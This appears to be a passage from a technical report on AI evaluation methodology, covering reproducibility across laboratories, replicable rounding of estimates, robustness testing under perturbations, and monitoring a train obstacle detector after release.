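| Grader | Rule-based, version 2, compared with a person's marks on 100 answers |
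| Result | 80%, ±4.6 points for similar questions and ±1.5 for these 200 |
| Variance | 0.10 between questions, 0.06 within |

The entry for hardware is incomplete because customers often cannot find out what a provider's server uses. The tester should say so, since a later change in the score could come from a change in hardware. The tester should also attach the result of every run on every question, so that readers can calculate either margin, check for groups of related questions and make a paired comparison with another system.

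Princeton University also asks evaluators to release transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. Its researchers used transcripts to find incorrect charges and refunds, the most common rule violation in their customer-service tests. But transcripts can reveal the test questions, so if those must stay secret, the tester can publish results by question number and show the transcripts to the certifier in confidence.

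## Getting the same result from independent testers

A second laboratory can repeat a test if the first has disclosed every setting. Finding out whether it would get the same figure requires an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories test the same system to the same specification and their results are compared.

### Variation between laboratories

In the basic model of ISO's accuracy standard, two kinds of error affect each result. One changes from run to run. The other stays the same within a laboratory, for example because its staff mount the camera slightly too low. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

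$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_r^2+\sigma_L^2.$$

Here $\sigma_r^2$ is the repeatability variance, $\sigma_L^2$ is the variance between laboratories and $\sigma_R^2$ is the reproducibility variance. A laboratory that tests alone can measure only $\sigma_r^2$.

Suppose three laboratories test release 1.0 of the train detector, with three runs of 10,000 approaches each.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance |
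|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 0.72% | 0.80% | 0.67% | 0.73% | 0.0043 |
| Laboratory 2 | 0.95% | 1.10% | 1.01% | 1.02% | 0.0057 |
| Laboratory 3 | 0.70% | 0.88% | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.0081 |

The repeatability variance is the average of the last column, 0.0060. The three laboratory averages have a variance of 0.0234, but some of this comes from variation between runs, because each average includes only three runs. Subtracting 0.0060/3 leaves a variance between laboratories of 0.0214. Adding the repeatability variance gives a reproducibility variance of 0.0274. The corresponding standard deviation is 0.17 percentage points, about twice the 0.08 points within a laboratory.

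If the errors follow a bell curve, two results differ by less than 2.77 standard deviations 95% of the time. That limit is 0.22 points for two runs in the same laboratory and 0.46 points for runs in different laboratories. Ten times as many approaches per run would cut the standard deviation within a laboratory to about 0.025 points, but the reproducibility standard deviation would fall only to 0.15 points.

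Three laboratories give a very rough estimate of how much results vary between laboratories. The standard deviation of their averages is 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.96. A useful comparison needs more laboratories, even if each does fewer runs.

### Joint tests of language models

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the closest public equivalent for language models, a pilot from late 2024. Government institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, on the same public benchmarks. The benchmarks included GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension, partly with questions that the text does not answer.

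| | Singapore | UK | US | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 11.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.8 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 22.2 |

The UK and US reported margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5 points on GSM8K without defining them, but the margins match one standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. Differences between runs can therefore explain at most about 0.3 out of the variance of 11.5, so nearly all of it came from differences between the laboratories.

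The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the rule for extracting the answer from the model's text and the limit on the length of its reasoning. After they aligned these, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. The remaining gap may come from the eight worked examples in the prompt, because Singapore and the US used the same set and the UK apparently did not.

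The second set of GSM8K scores is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it looks, because the institutes knew one another's results when they made the corrections. A better check would be to add both details to the specification and give it to a fourth laboratory that has not seen the scores. The network discussed registering the method before testing.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and it scored 9.4 points higher than the UK institute. ISO's definition treats this gap as a difference between methods, so it does not count towards the reproducibility variance. But a buyer who saw only the three scores could not tell that the methods differed.

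Later exercises involved more countries but less repetition. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, which covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports it in two parts.

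In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran all the main tests, with 156 tasks per language and one run per model in each language. The other institutes translated tasks and marked the results. Nobody can calculate variance between laboratories from these runs, but the marking varied. Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same sequence of actions was harmful, and some gave a pass or fail where others chose "not applicable". The two language models that served as judges disagreed with the human marks in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the judge. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which covers a follow-up exercise, attributes such inconsistencies to differing opinions about a task and its context.

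In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office started from common baseline settings, including a temperature of 0.7 and ten attempts per task. Each then varied different settings, so they divided the work rather than repeating it. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, while higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, identifies it as Model F.

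Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every institute in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks, with their tools, for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute that doesn't run the models can check the questions and the marking, but it has no score of its own to compare with the lead institute's, so it cannot detect errors in the lead institute's software that way.

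The network has since agreed on written guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* announced in July 2026. The guidance covers the comparability of settings and scoring, the two things that caused problems in the pilot. It does not cover agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*.

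### Standard procedures that give different figures

Weng and colleagues looked for the same problem in robot testing. ISO 9283, a standard for industrial arms, measures how precisely a robot returns to a position. In their version, the robot moves its hand to a random target, returns to a reference point, holds still for three seconds and starts again. The standard recommends 20 to 50 returns, but they used 250 in each of three trials. The average was the same across trials for the UR10e arm but not for the G1 humanoid. They then ran 200 trials of 700 returns each on the G1, and the averages still differed.

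In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) tested NADE, a simulation that makes dangerous traffic more common and reweights the results. They ran the published program 100 times on one simulated vehicle and got 100 different crash rates. The longest run took nearly 90,000 tests. For two other vehicles, which were generally worse, no run took more than about 4,000. A laboratory therefore could not have predicted how many tests it would need.

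How far apart the hundred estimates are matters more than the fact that they all differ, because two figures with many decimal places almost never match exactly. Each run stopped when its calculated margin of error reached 3% of the estimate. In the original study by Feng and colleagues, the vehicle that Capito and colleagues appear to have used crashed in 4.6% of NADE tests. At that crash rate, a true margin of 3% takes at least 89,000 tests, about as many as the longest run had. The average run had about 12,000, which gives a margin of at least 8%, so most runs probably stopped before their true margin reached 3%.

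Disagreement can also reverse a ranking. Capito and colleagues tested two controllers for a simulated walking robot 35 times each, pushing the robot and recording whether it fell. In 35 of the 1,225 possible pairs of results, the controllers ranked in the opposite order from the rest. A buyer who commissioned one test of each would have had about a 3% chance of choosing the wrong one.

### Rounding to shared intervals

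Rounding can make two laboratories' figures match exactly, but it can also widen the difference between them. Suppose the laboratories measure miss rates of 0.74% and 0.81%, and each reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its result. If the intervals have edges at 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.2%, both report 0.95%. If the edges are at 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.3%, one reports 0.55% and the other 1.05%, which increases the difference from 0.07 to 0.5 percentage points.

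Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, reduce this risk by placing the edges at random. Before the test, someone draws the position of the first edge from anywhere between 0 and the interval width $\alpha$, and all laboratories use it. If two estimates are a distance $d$ apart, with $d$ less than $\alpha$, an edge falls between them with probability $d/\alpha$. In the example this is 0.07/0.5, or 14%. If both estimates are within $\gamma$ of the true value, they are at most $2\gamma$ apart, so

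$$\text{probability of different rounded results}\le\frac{2\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

This holds for any true value and any pattern of errors within $\pm\gamma$. The resulting figure is less accurate, though, because the midpoint can be up to $\alpha/2$ from the estimate and therefore up to $\gamma+\alpha/2$ from the truth.

The laboratories must share the random number. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) calls sharing it crucial and cites learning tasks for which no method can guarantee matching outputs without it. Capito and colleagues suggest that a regulator draw the number and give it to the laboratories as a "secret" code. Secrecy matters because a maker who could choose the interval's edges after seeing a result of 1.1% would place its midpoint below 1%.

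Getting two laboratories to report identical figures takes far more testing than getting an accurate figure from one. A certifier who wants the train detector's miss rate to within 0.25 percentage points with 99% confidence needs about 7,800 approaches if the true rate is 0.74%. If two laboratories must also report identical figures 90% of the time, the method of Impagliazzo and colleagues uses intervals 0.46 points wide and requires each estimate to be within 0.0185 points of the true rate. That takes about 1.4 million approaches per laboratory, or 182 times as many.

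Most of that increase protects against estimates that are as far apart as the margin allows. If the errors follow a bell curve, most pairs of estimates are much closer together, and about 79,000 approaches are enough with slightly narrower intervals. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that, in general, halving the permitted rate of disagreement takes about four times as many tests, whatever method is used.

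Capito and colleagues combined the rounding with importance sampling and fixed the number of tests in advance. On a simulated pendulum, 100 repeats gave identical results for each of three controllers. But each repeat used 145,800 tests, and the intervals were 14 percentage points wide on a scale they assumed ended at 30%, so only three or four answers were possible. For the walking robot, the intervals were 29 points wide on a scale ending at 35%.

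### Errors in the guarantee for narrower intervals

To get finer intervals with fewer tests, Weng and colleagues dropped the requirement that the intervals' edges be random. For the humanoid, they set $\gamma=0.1$ mm with 95% confidence and 90% agreement between laboratories, and their formula then gives intervals 0.19 mm wide. This width cannot be right in general, because two estimates that are both within 0.1 mm of the truth can be 0.2 mm apart, too far for one 0.19 mm interval to contain both.

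The error is in an integral. Their proof gives the distance $d$ between two accurate estimates a density that simplifies to $(2\gamma-d)/2\gamma^2$. With random edges, the two fall in the same interval with probability $1-d/\alpha$. For $\alpha$ up to $2\gamma$, the overall probability is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\int_0^\alpha\left(1-\frac{d}{\alpha}\right)(2\gamma-d)\,\mathrm{d}d=\frac{2\gamma\alpha-\alpha^2/3}{4\gamma^2}.$$

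The 2025 text gives $(4\gamma\alpha-\alpha^2)/4\gamma^2$ instead. This is the probability that the estimates are less than $\alpha$ apart, but an edge can still fall between them. For the humanoid, the printed expression gives 99.7% and the correct one gives 65%. Allowing for the 5% chance that each estimate is inaccurate lowers these figures to 90% and 58.5%.

Even the corrected figure is not guaranteed, because the proof treats a density that spreads estimates evenly between $-\gamma$ and $+\gamma$ from the truth as the worst case. If each estimate were instead equally likely to fall at either end of that range, half of all pairs would be $2\gamma$ apart and could never share an interval of 0.19 mm.

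The bound of $2\gamma/\alpha$ avoids this problem. If each estimate is within $\gamma$ with probability $1-c$, agreement of at least $1-\beta$ requires

$$(1-c)^2\left(1-\frac{2\gamma}{\alpha}\right)\ge 1-\beta.$$

At 95% confidence, $(1-c)^2$ is 90.25%, so the chance that an interval edge falls between the estimates must be very small. This would require intervals 72 mm wide, although Weng and colleagues assumed that no displacement exceeds 6 mm. At 99% confidence, the width falls to about 2.45 mm. The rounded figure could then be 1.3 mm from the true value, compared with 0.195 mm in their calculation.

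All of this assumes that the edges are drawn at random. Fixed edges give no guarantee at any width, because the true value may lie exactly on an edge. Each accurate estimate then has about an even chance of falling on either side, so two laboratories disagree about half the time, however many tests they run. Random edges make this unlikely for a particular robot, but still possible, and the promised 90% is an average over all possible edge positions.

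### The number of tests

A second error affects the claimed saving in tests. Weng and colleagues stop a test using an empirical Bernstein bound, a confidence limit that tightens when the results vary little. They adapted it from Maurer's *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009). For results that range from 0 to $b$, with observed variance $V$, the test can stop once

$$\gamma\ge\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/c)}{n}}+\frac{7b\ln(2/c)}{3(n-1)}.$$

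The $b^2$ in the last term of the printed version is a mistake, because $\gamma$ is in millimetres for the humanoid and $b^2$ would be in square millimetres.

For NADE, $b$ is the most that a single test can add to the estimate, and Weng and colleagues set it to $10^{-4}$, with $\gamma=3\times10^{-9}$ and 99% confidence. Because $b$ is so small, squaring it reduces the last term from about 412,000 tests to about 41. The larger figure is more than four times the number of tests in the longest of the original runs.

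Weng and colleagues report that their longest run took about 600 times fewer tests than the longest original one, or around 150 tests. The correct formula does not allow a run to stop that early with these settings. They also mention that no test contributed more than $3.4\times10^{-7}$. Using this as $b$ would reduce the requirement to about 1,400 tests, a saving of about 64-fold. However, the largest value seen so far is not a true upper limit, because a rare crash with a much larger weight may not have occurred yet.

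The humanoid trials do not have this problem. They stopped after 598 to 601 returns, whereas the printed formula would have required at least 3,100, so the software apparently used the correct term there.

### Why the repeated tests agreed

Despite these errors, the rounded results agreed more often than guaranteed. On the humanoid, 196 of 200 trials (98%) matched the baseline result. With NADE, 95 of 100 pairs matched. This is perhaps because the estimates varied far less than $\gamma$, in which case almost any rounding would have produced agreement.

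The humanoid results fit this explanation well. Stopping at about 600 returns implies that single displacements had a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm, so an average of 600 had a standard error of about 0.005 mm, a twentieth of $\gamma$. With intervals of 0.19 mm and randomly placed edges, about 3% of pairs should disagree, which is close to the 2% observed.

This calculation leaves out any drift in the robot between trials. But even if the true value lay exactly in the middle of an interval, where rounding hides the most variation, a 2% mismatch would imply a standard deviation of only about 0.04 mm. All 200 trials also used the same intervals and the same baseline, so they do not show how the method performs when the true value is near an edge.

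If the standard error was near 0.005 mm, the ordinary procedure was already quite consistent. With 700 returns, two unrounded averages would usually differ by less than 0.013 mm. Such a difference would count as a repeatability failure only because Weng and colleagues require identical results.

The NADE results are harder to explain. The average estimate was about $1.7\times10^{-7}$ crashes per test. If no test contributed more than $3.4\times10^{-7}$, at least half of the tests must have ended in a crash, compared with 4.6% in the original study. At 4.6%, a run of 150 tests would contain about seven crashes, and its estimate would have a standard error of at least 37%. But 95 of 100 pairs could fall in the same interval only if the standard error was about 0.6% or less. The vehicle or the program may have differed from the original, or the runs may not have been independent. Other researchers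 would need the individual test results to find out.

### Rounded values, intervals or a verdict

Rounded values are easy to compare, but rounding can create or hide differences. Weng and colleagues also measured how closely the G1 follows commands to walk at a given speed. In simulation, 40 trials using four sampling methods all gave an error score of 0.47. On the real robot, two trials a week apart both gave 0.39. Weng and colleagues conclude that the robot performs differently in simulation and in reality. But their rounding intervals were about 0.076 wide, so 0.39 and 0.47 are probably the midpoints of neighbouring intervals. The unrounded scores could have been nearly equal, such as 0.429 and 0.431, or almost 0.15 apart.

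A laboratory should publish its unrounded estimate with a confidence interval, because readers can't recover the original estimate from a rounded one. A certifier who wants matching figures can add the rounded value. The interval should use the reproducibility variance if someone has measured it. In the example with three laboratories, an interval based on one laboratory's own runs would be about half as wide as it should be.

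Finally, the certifier decides whether the detector passes, which is also a form of rounding, with a single edge at the pass mark. In the earlier test, a detector passes if it misses at most 22 of 3,130 approaches. If two laboratories independently run this test on a detector that has probability $q$ of passing, they reach different verdicts with probability $2q(1-q)$.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
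|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 9% |
| 0.74% | 46% | 50% |
| 1.0% | 5% | 10% |

The pass mark of 22 misses corresponds to a measured rate of about 0.7%, so two testers would reach opposite verdicts on the example detector, at 0.74%, half the time. A larger test would narrow the range of miss rates for which this happens, but a detector exactly at the pass mark would still have about an even chance of passing. Variation between laboratories widens the range. In the example, where the standard deviation between laboratories is 0.15 points, this variation raises the chance of disagreement over a detector that misses 0.5% from 9% to about 22%.

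Impagliazzo and colleagues use a random cutoff for a similar problem, finding all items whose frequency exceeds a given threshold. Here, the regulator would secretly draw a pass mark at random between, say, 0.65% and 0.8% and give it to both laboratories. If their tests were large enough, the laboratories would then agree more often, because the pass mark would rarely fall between their estimates. But two makers with equally good detectors could receive different verdicts because of the draw, which would be hard to defend in a safety decision.

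A third verdict, "inconclusive", is easier to justify. The detector passes if the whole confidence interval for its miss rate is below 1%, fails if it is all above 1%, and otherwise needs more testing. Suppose each laboratory runs 10,000 approaches and uses one-sided 95% limits that include the variation between laboratories. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.74% then has about a 45% chance of passing at a single laboratory and less than a 0.1% chance of failing. Two laboratories may still report "pass" and "inconclusive", but they will almost never report "pass" and "fail". If the certifier averages the results of three laboratories, the chance of passing rises to about 84%. Running all 30,000 approaches at one laboratory would raise it only to about 51%, because that laboratory's error would remain.

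## Testing changed conditions before and after release

When several laboratories agree on a detector's miss rate, the figure holds only for the conditions in their specification. Fog can thicken, dirt can build up on the lens, and the operator can run more trains at night. Testers can measure some of these effects before release by changing the inputs, but the operator has to watch for the rest after release.

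### Performance as a curve

A perturbation test changes ordinary inputs in one way and measures how much performance falls. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods, tells developers to describe the type, variability and intensity of the changes that can occur in the system's intended use, and to justify that description. Its examples include power-line noise in heart recordings, background noise in speech and the gradual degradation of sensors.

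For language models, typical changes are typos and rewording, and their effects vary widely. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that rephrasing the prompt template lowered accuracy from 98% to 71% on one task but only from 97% to 92% on another.

Testers should measure accuracy at several levels of severity and report the curve, because a single level gives little information. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five image classifiers on 1,000 photographs with ten kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and darkening, each applied at ten levels. Accuracy usually fell gradually, but the shape of the curve depended on the kind of damage. All five classifiers performed worse with many small patches, which resemble snow, than with one large patch covering the same area.

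Severity also needs a unit that another laboratory can reproduce. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) describes very heavy fog by a density coefficient, β = 0.12. In the usual model of fog, the light reaching the camera from an object at distance $d$ is multiplied by $e^{-\beta d}$, and visibility is about $3/\beta$. This fog therefore has a visibility of about 25 m if $d$ is in metres, but the same coefficient describes a different fog if the software uses another scale for depth. The train detector's limit of 300 m corresponds to a β of 0.01 per metre.

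Suppose a tester adds fog to recordings of approaches in clear, dry daylight, and weather records show how common each level is.

| Visibility | Share of dry daylight approaches | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 m | 95% | 0.1% |
| 600 to 1,000 m | 4% | 1% |
| 300 to 600 m | 1% | 6.5% |

The average is 0.2%, the figure for "day" in the earlier examples. The thickest fog accounts for 1% of approaches but about a third of the misses. If both foggy classes became twice as common, the average would rise to 0.3%.

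Under the draft standard, the tester sets a limit on the drop in performance beforehand, and the system counts as robust if the measured drop is smaller. This rule alone can favor a poor detector, because one that misses 5% of obstacles in clear air and 5.5% in fog has a smaller drop than one whose miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. A certifier should therefore also limit the miss rate itself at each level. The draft also requires testing meaningful combinations of conditions, which for the train would include fog in darkness.

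### Average and worst case

Testing a system with random changes measures its average performance. A worst-case test searches within a fixed bound for any change that causes a failure. If one noise pattern in a million makes a classifier mislabel a photograph, testing with random noise will almost never reveal the error, but the classifier fails the worst-case test on that photograph.

The two can rank systems in opposite orders. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of training image classifiers to resist changes. One classifier had trained on images with random noise, and another on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause errors. The table shows the approximate share of all test images that each classified correctly. Each noise level is the largest change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

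| Training | No change | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.12 | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial examples | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

With mild noise, the noise-trained classifier scores about 10 points higher than the other. Under attack, it gets nothing right, while the other still gets almost half right. The ranking also reverses under random noise alone, at a noise level somewhere between 0.08 and 0.10, so a tester who reports only one level can decide which system looks better by choosing that level.

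The choice of metric matters too. Zhang and colleagues report noise results only for images that a classifier first got right. By this measure, the adversarially trained classifier scores higher even at a noise level of 0.03, with 99.6% against 99.1%. The table's figures are those shares multiplied by each classifier's accuracy on unchanged images, so they omit any wrong answers that noise corrected.

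Worst-case results matter most where someone may try to fool the system. For a train in bad weather, the average is usually more relevant because, as Lohn points out, snow does not adapt to a classifier's weaknesses. A worst-case score also depends on how well the test searches for failures. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that ranking models by their resistance to a particular attack may not give their true worst-case ranking, because the attack may miss some failures.

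### Are the changes arbitrary?

One possible objection is that whoever chooses the changes also decides the result. The reversal between noise levels of 0.08 and 0.10 supports this objection, because nothing about a railway determines which level is right.

Testers can tie the severity of a changed condition to measurements in the field. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define outdoor light in lux, with twilight ending at 10.8, so testers can use a light meter beside the track to measure how often each level occurs. They can then check the artificial images against real ones. If the detector misses 6.5% of obstacles in artificial fog with a visibility of 300 to 600 m but 12% in real fog of the same density, the artificial fog is too easy.

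*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) instead grades distortions by how much they reduce people's accuracy. This scale suits comparisons with human drivers but does not show how often a distortion occurs. If nobody knows how common the changes are, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a deliberately conservative estimate.

Field measurements are a good basis for choosing which changes in weather, light and sensor noise to test. They help less with rewording, which has no natural unit of measurement, although testers can take real users' wordings from logs. In both cases, the choice of changes is still a judgement, but other people can check it.

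### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the first part of the 24029 series on neural networks, sorts methods for assessing robustness into three classes. One class, statistical methods, includes the perturbation curve. These methods measure performance on specified data and can show, with a stated confidence, whether performance reaches a threshold. Their results support claims only about the population that the data represent.

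Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car that a network should still label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Each check can return a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. If a tester checks 1,000 photographs and gets 900 proofs, 40 counterexamples and 60 inconclusive results, the network is stable on between 90% and 96% of the photographs.

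Each proof covers only one photograph. Proofs about all possible inputs are easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. Large networks can be too demanding for formal methods. A proof about artificial fog also does not show that the fog is realistic.

Empirical methods, such as field trials and expert judgement, can reveal problems missing from the test data, but they prove little about how common those problems are. ISO/IEC notes that their results are "not necessarily reproducible" because the assessment is partly subjective, and says that evaluators usually need to combine them with statistical methods. For the train detector, a field trial might reveal that wet rails reflect the headlights. The tester could then add reflections to the perturbation test and measure their effect.

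### Beyond the tested conditions

Perturbation tests cover changes that testers anticipate, but conditions in use can differ from test conditions in many ways at once, which is called distribution shift. Lohn argued in 2020 that certifiers need to know how well a system performs outside the distribution it was tested on. Test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, but a system in use will encounter other cases.

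He considered the obvious alternative, software that recognises unfamiliar inputs, and found it insufficient. Such software helps if the system can stop or hand over to a person, but a car without a steering wheel cannot hand over to a sleeping passenger. A train has better options because it can brake, though unnecessary stops have drawbacks.

Lohn therefore suggested grading conditions from familiar to very unfamiliar, estimating how often each grade occurs, and setting a required performance for each. Suppose 97% of the train's approaches fall within the tested conditions, where the miss rate is 0.74%. Another 2.5% are somewhat unfamiliar, with a miss rate of 5%, and 0.5% are very unfamiliar, with a miss rate of 40%. The overall miss rate is then 1.04%, and the two unfamiliar grades account for nearly a third of it.

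He also argued that neural networks are less brittle than commonly thought, because accuracy declined gradually in his tests. But average accuracy over 1,000 photographs would fall smoothly even if the classifier failed suddenly on each photograph at a different level of blur. The gradual decline is therefore weak evidence of how suddenly a detector may stop detecting a particular person.

More recent work still finds that ordinary weather and light have large effects. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared detection in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and found it least stable at night. But real test data are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one public set of real driving images in fog has only 101 of them. If each image showed one obstacle and a detector missed none, the test would show only that its miss rate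 was probably below about 2.9%.

### Estimating performance without labels

Labelling new images is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled ones. One method reweights old labelled results to match the new inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the usual assumption that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed.

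Another approach estimates accuracy from the system's own confidence scores. Suppose the cat and dog classifier gets 90% of labelled photographs right, and 90% of its confidence scores on them are above 0.7. If only 84% of its scores on new photographs are above 0.7, its estimated accuracy on those photographs is 84%. This assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on new photographs as on old ones. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many methods of matching confidence to accuracy struggle to keep the two matched when the data shifts.

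A third method estimates a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data. This works if the two accuracies fall on a straight line when plotted for many models. The tester needs labelled results from other models under the same shift, and the new model must fall on the same line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns of spurious predictions from models trained on uncurated text data.

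*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for estimating accuracy without labels, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Nine methods scored above 0.7 on a common set of artificially damaged images, but none did on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. A high score shows only that a method ranked the models well, and its accuracy estimates could still all be 10 points too high.

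The worst failures occurred with groups for which models had learned a false association. One test set consisted of photographs of blond men from a collection of celebrity photographs. Models had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently labelled these men as not blond, and methods based on confidence ranked the models inaccurately. Yu and colleagues found no such failure when they tested single categories without a strong false association.

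Two other methods nearly reversed the ranking, with scores of −0.92 and −0.83. This is probably because they compare the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in ordinary data, where most people are not blond. Everyone in the test set is blond, so a model that labels them all correctly looks worse than one that labels them all "not blond".

Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change. On the railway, this would happen if a new rule classified large plastic sheets as obstacles. The images would look the same, but the detector's miss rate would rise as soon as the rule took effect.

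*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model under test, and adds a second, general-purpose model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from its better method were off by less than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to warn of a collapse in performance but far too imprecise to check a 1% miss rate.

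A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently in use.

### Monitoring the operational profile

After release, the operator should log the conditions of each approach, such as time, light, visibility, location and software version, and compare them with the assumed profile. ISO/IEC's draft treats even a changed mix of familiar cases as a robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of speakers are men.

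Suppose night approaches on the train line rise from 10% to 20% of the total, and drivers and track inspectors log about 100 obstacles a quarter. The operator expects about 10 of them at night and investigates if there are 18 or more. If the share is still 10%, the chance of a false alarm in any quarter is 1%. If it has risen to 20%, the chance of an alarm is 73% in the first quarter and 93% within two.

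The operator could detect the change sooner from the timetable, before the first additional night train leaves. If obstacles are twice as common per kilometer at night, a rise in night's share of approaches from 10% to 20% corresponds to a rise in its share of the distance trains run from about 5% to 11%. The operator still needs the obstacle log to check the conversion from distance to approaches.

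Counting misses would be much slower, because the expected number of misses per 100 obstacles rises only from 0.74 to 1.12. The operator would need about 6,800 obstacles, or 17 years of the log, to tell these rates apart with a 5% risk of each kind of error.

Once the operator has confirmed the change, the tester can reweight the results of the earlier test, which had 1,000 approaches in each condition.

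| | Night 10% | Night 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Day, rain and night shares | 70/20/10 | 60/20/20 |
| Estimated miss rate | 0.74% | 1.12% |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 0.96% | 1.39% |
| Expected misses per 400 obstacles | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The old test supported the claim of at most 1%, but no longer does under the new profile. With rain at 20%, it supports the claim only while night approaches make up no more than about 11%. An alarm at 18 obstacles in 100 is much too late for such a small margin, so the operator should get approval for timetable changes in advance or use a detector with a larger margin.

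The operator could limit night running or ask the maker for a better detector. More tests would narrow the uncertainty, and most should be at night, because the night results account for 58% of the variance under the new profile. The rate of false stops also needs recalculating.

### Drift and labelled samples

Reweighting assumes that the miss rate within each condition has stayed the same. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) explains that performance often declines slowly as dirt collects on sensors or landscapes change, and that even a sensor software update can shift the data. It calls detecting such shifts a major challenge.

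Simple statistics such as average brightness can give a warning but may not identify the cause. Darker images could come from more night trains, a dirty lens or both. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses this mixture of population changes and data faults. On the train, comparing images taken at the same time of day can separate the two. If noon images have also become darker in the same weather, the lens needs cleaning, and reweighting would give the wrong answer.

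The operator needs a random sample with correct labels to measure performance directly. Sampling only alarms or low-confidence cases would leave out obstacles that the detector confidently missed. For a language model, every request is a test case, so labelling 400 random requests estimates accuracy to within about 4 percentage points if accuracy is near 80%. Random footage from a train would show mostly empty track, so the train's operator should sample from the independent log of obstacles.

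A small sample can reveal a serious fault. Suppose a scratched lens raises the night miss rate from 4% to 20%, and the quarterly sample includes 20 night obstacles. Four or more misses would occur in about 59% of quarters with the scratch, and in fewer than 1% without it. The sample should also record where each obstacle was, since new night trains may run on darker track than the track used in the original test.

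ISO/IEC's draft requires operators to collect representative data regularly and check them against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose continuous monitoring with a Bayesian network that uses current measurements of the surroundings to estimate how safely the detector is working and how uncertain that estimate is. A train could slow down when the estimate falls, but the estimate depends on the data and assumptions behind the network.

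### When an update voids the figure

If the maker retrains the detector, the old miss rate no longer applies, and the tester has to run a new test on cases the developers have not used. For a system that keeps learning while in use, the draft standard requires tests on both the old and new data, because the system may get worse at cases it used to handle.

Some updates leave the trained network unchanged but run it on another chip or with a different number format. ISO/IEC's draft warns that such changes can affect robustness and recommends measuring their impact. The tester can run both versions on the same recordings and compare their outputs without needing labels.

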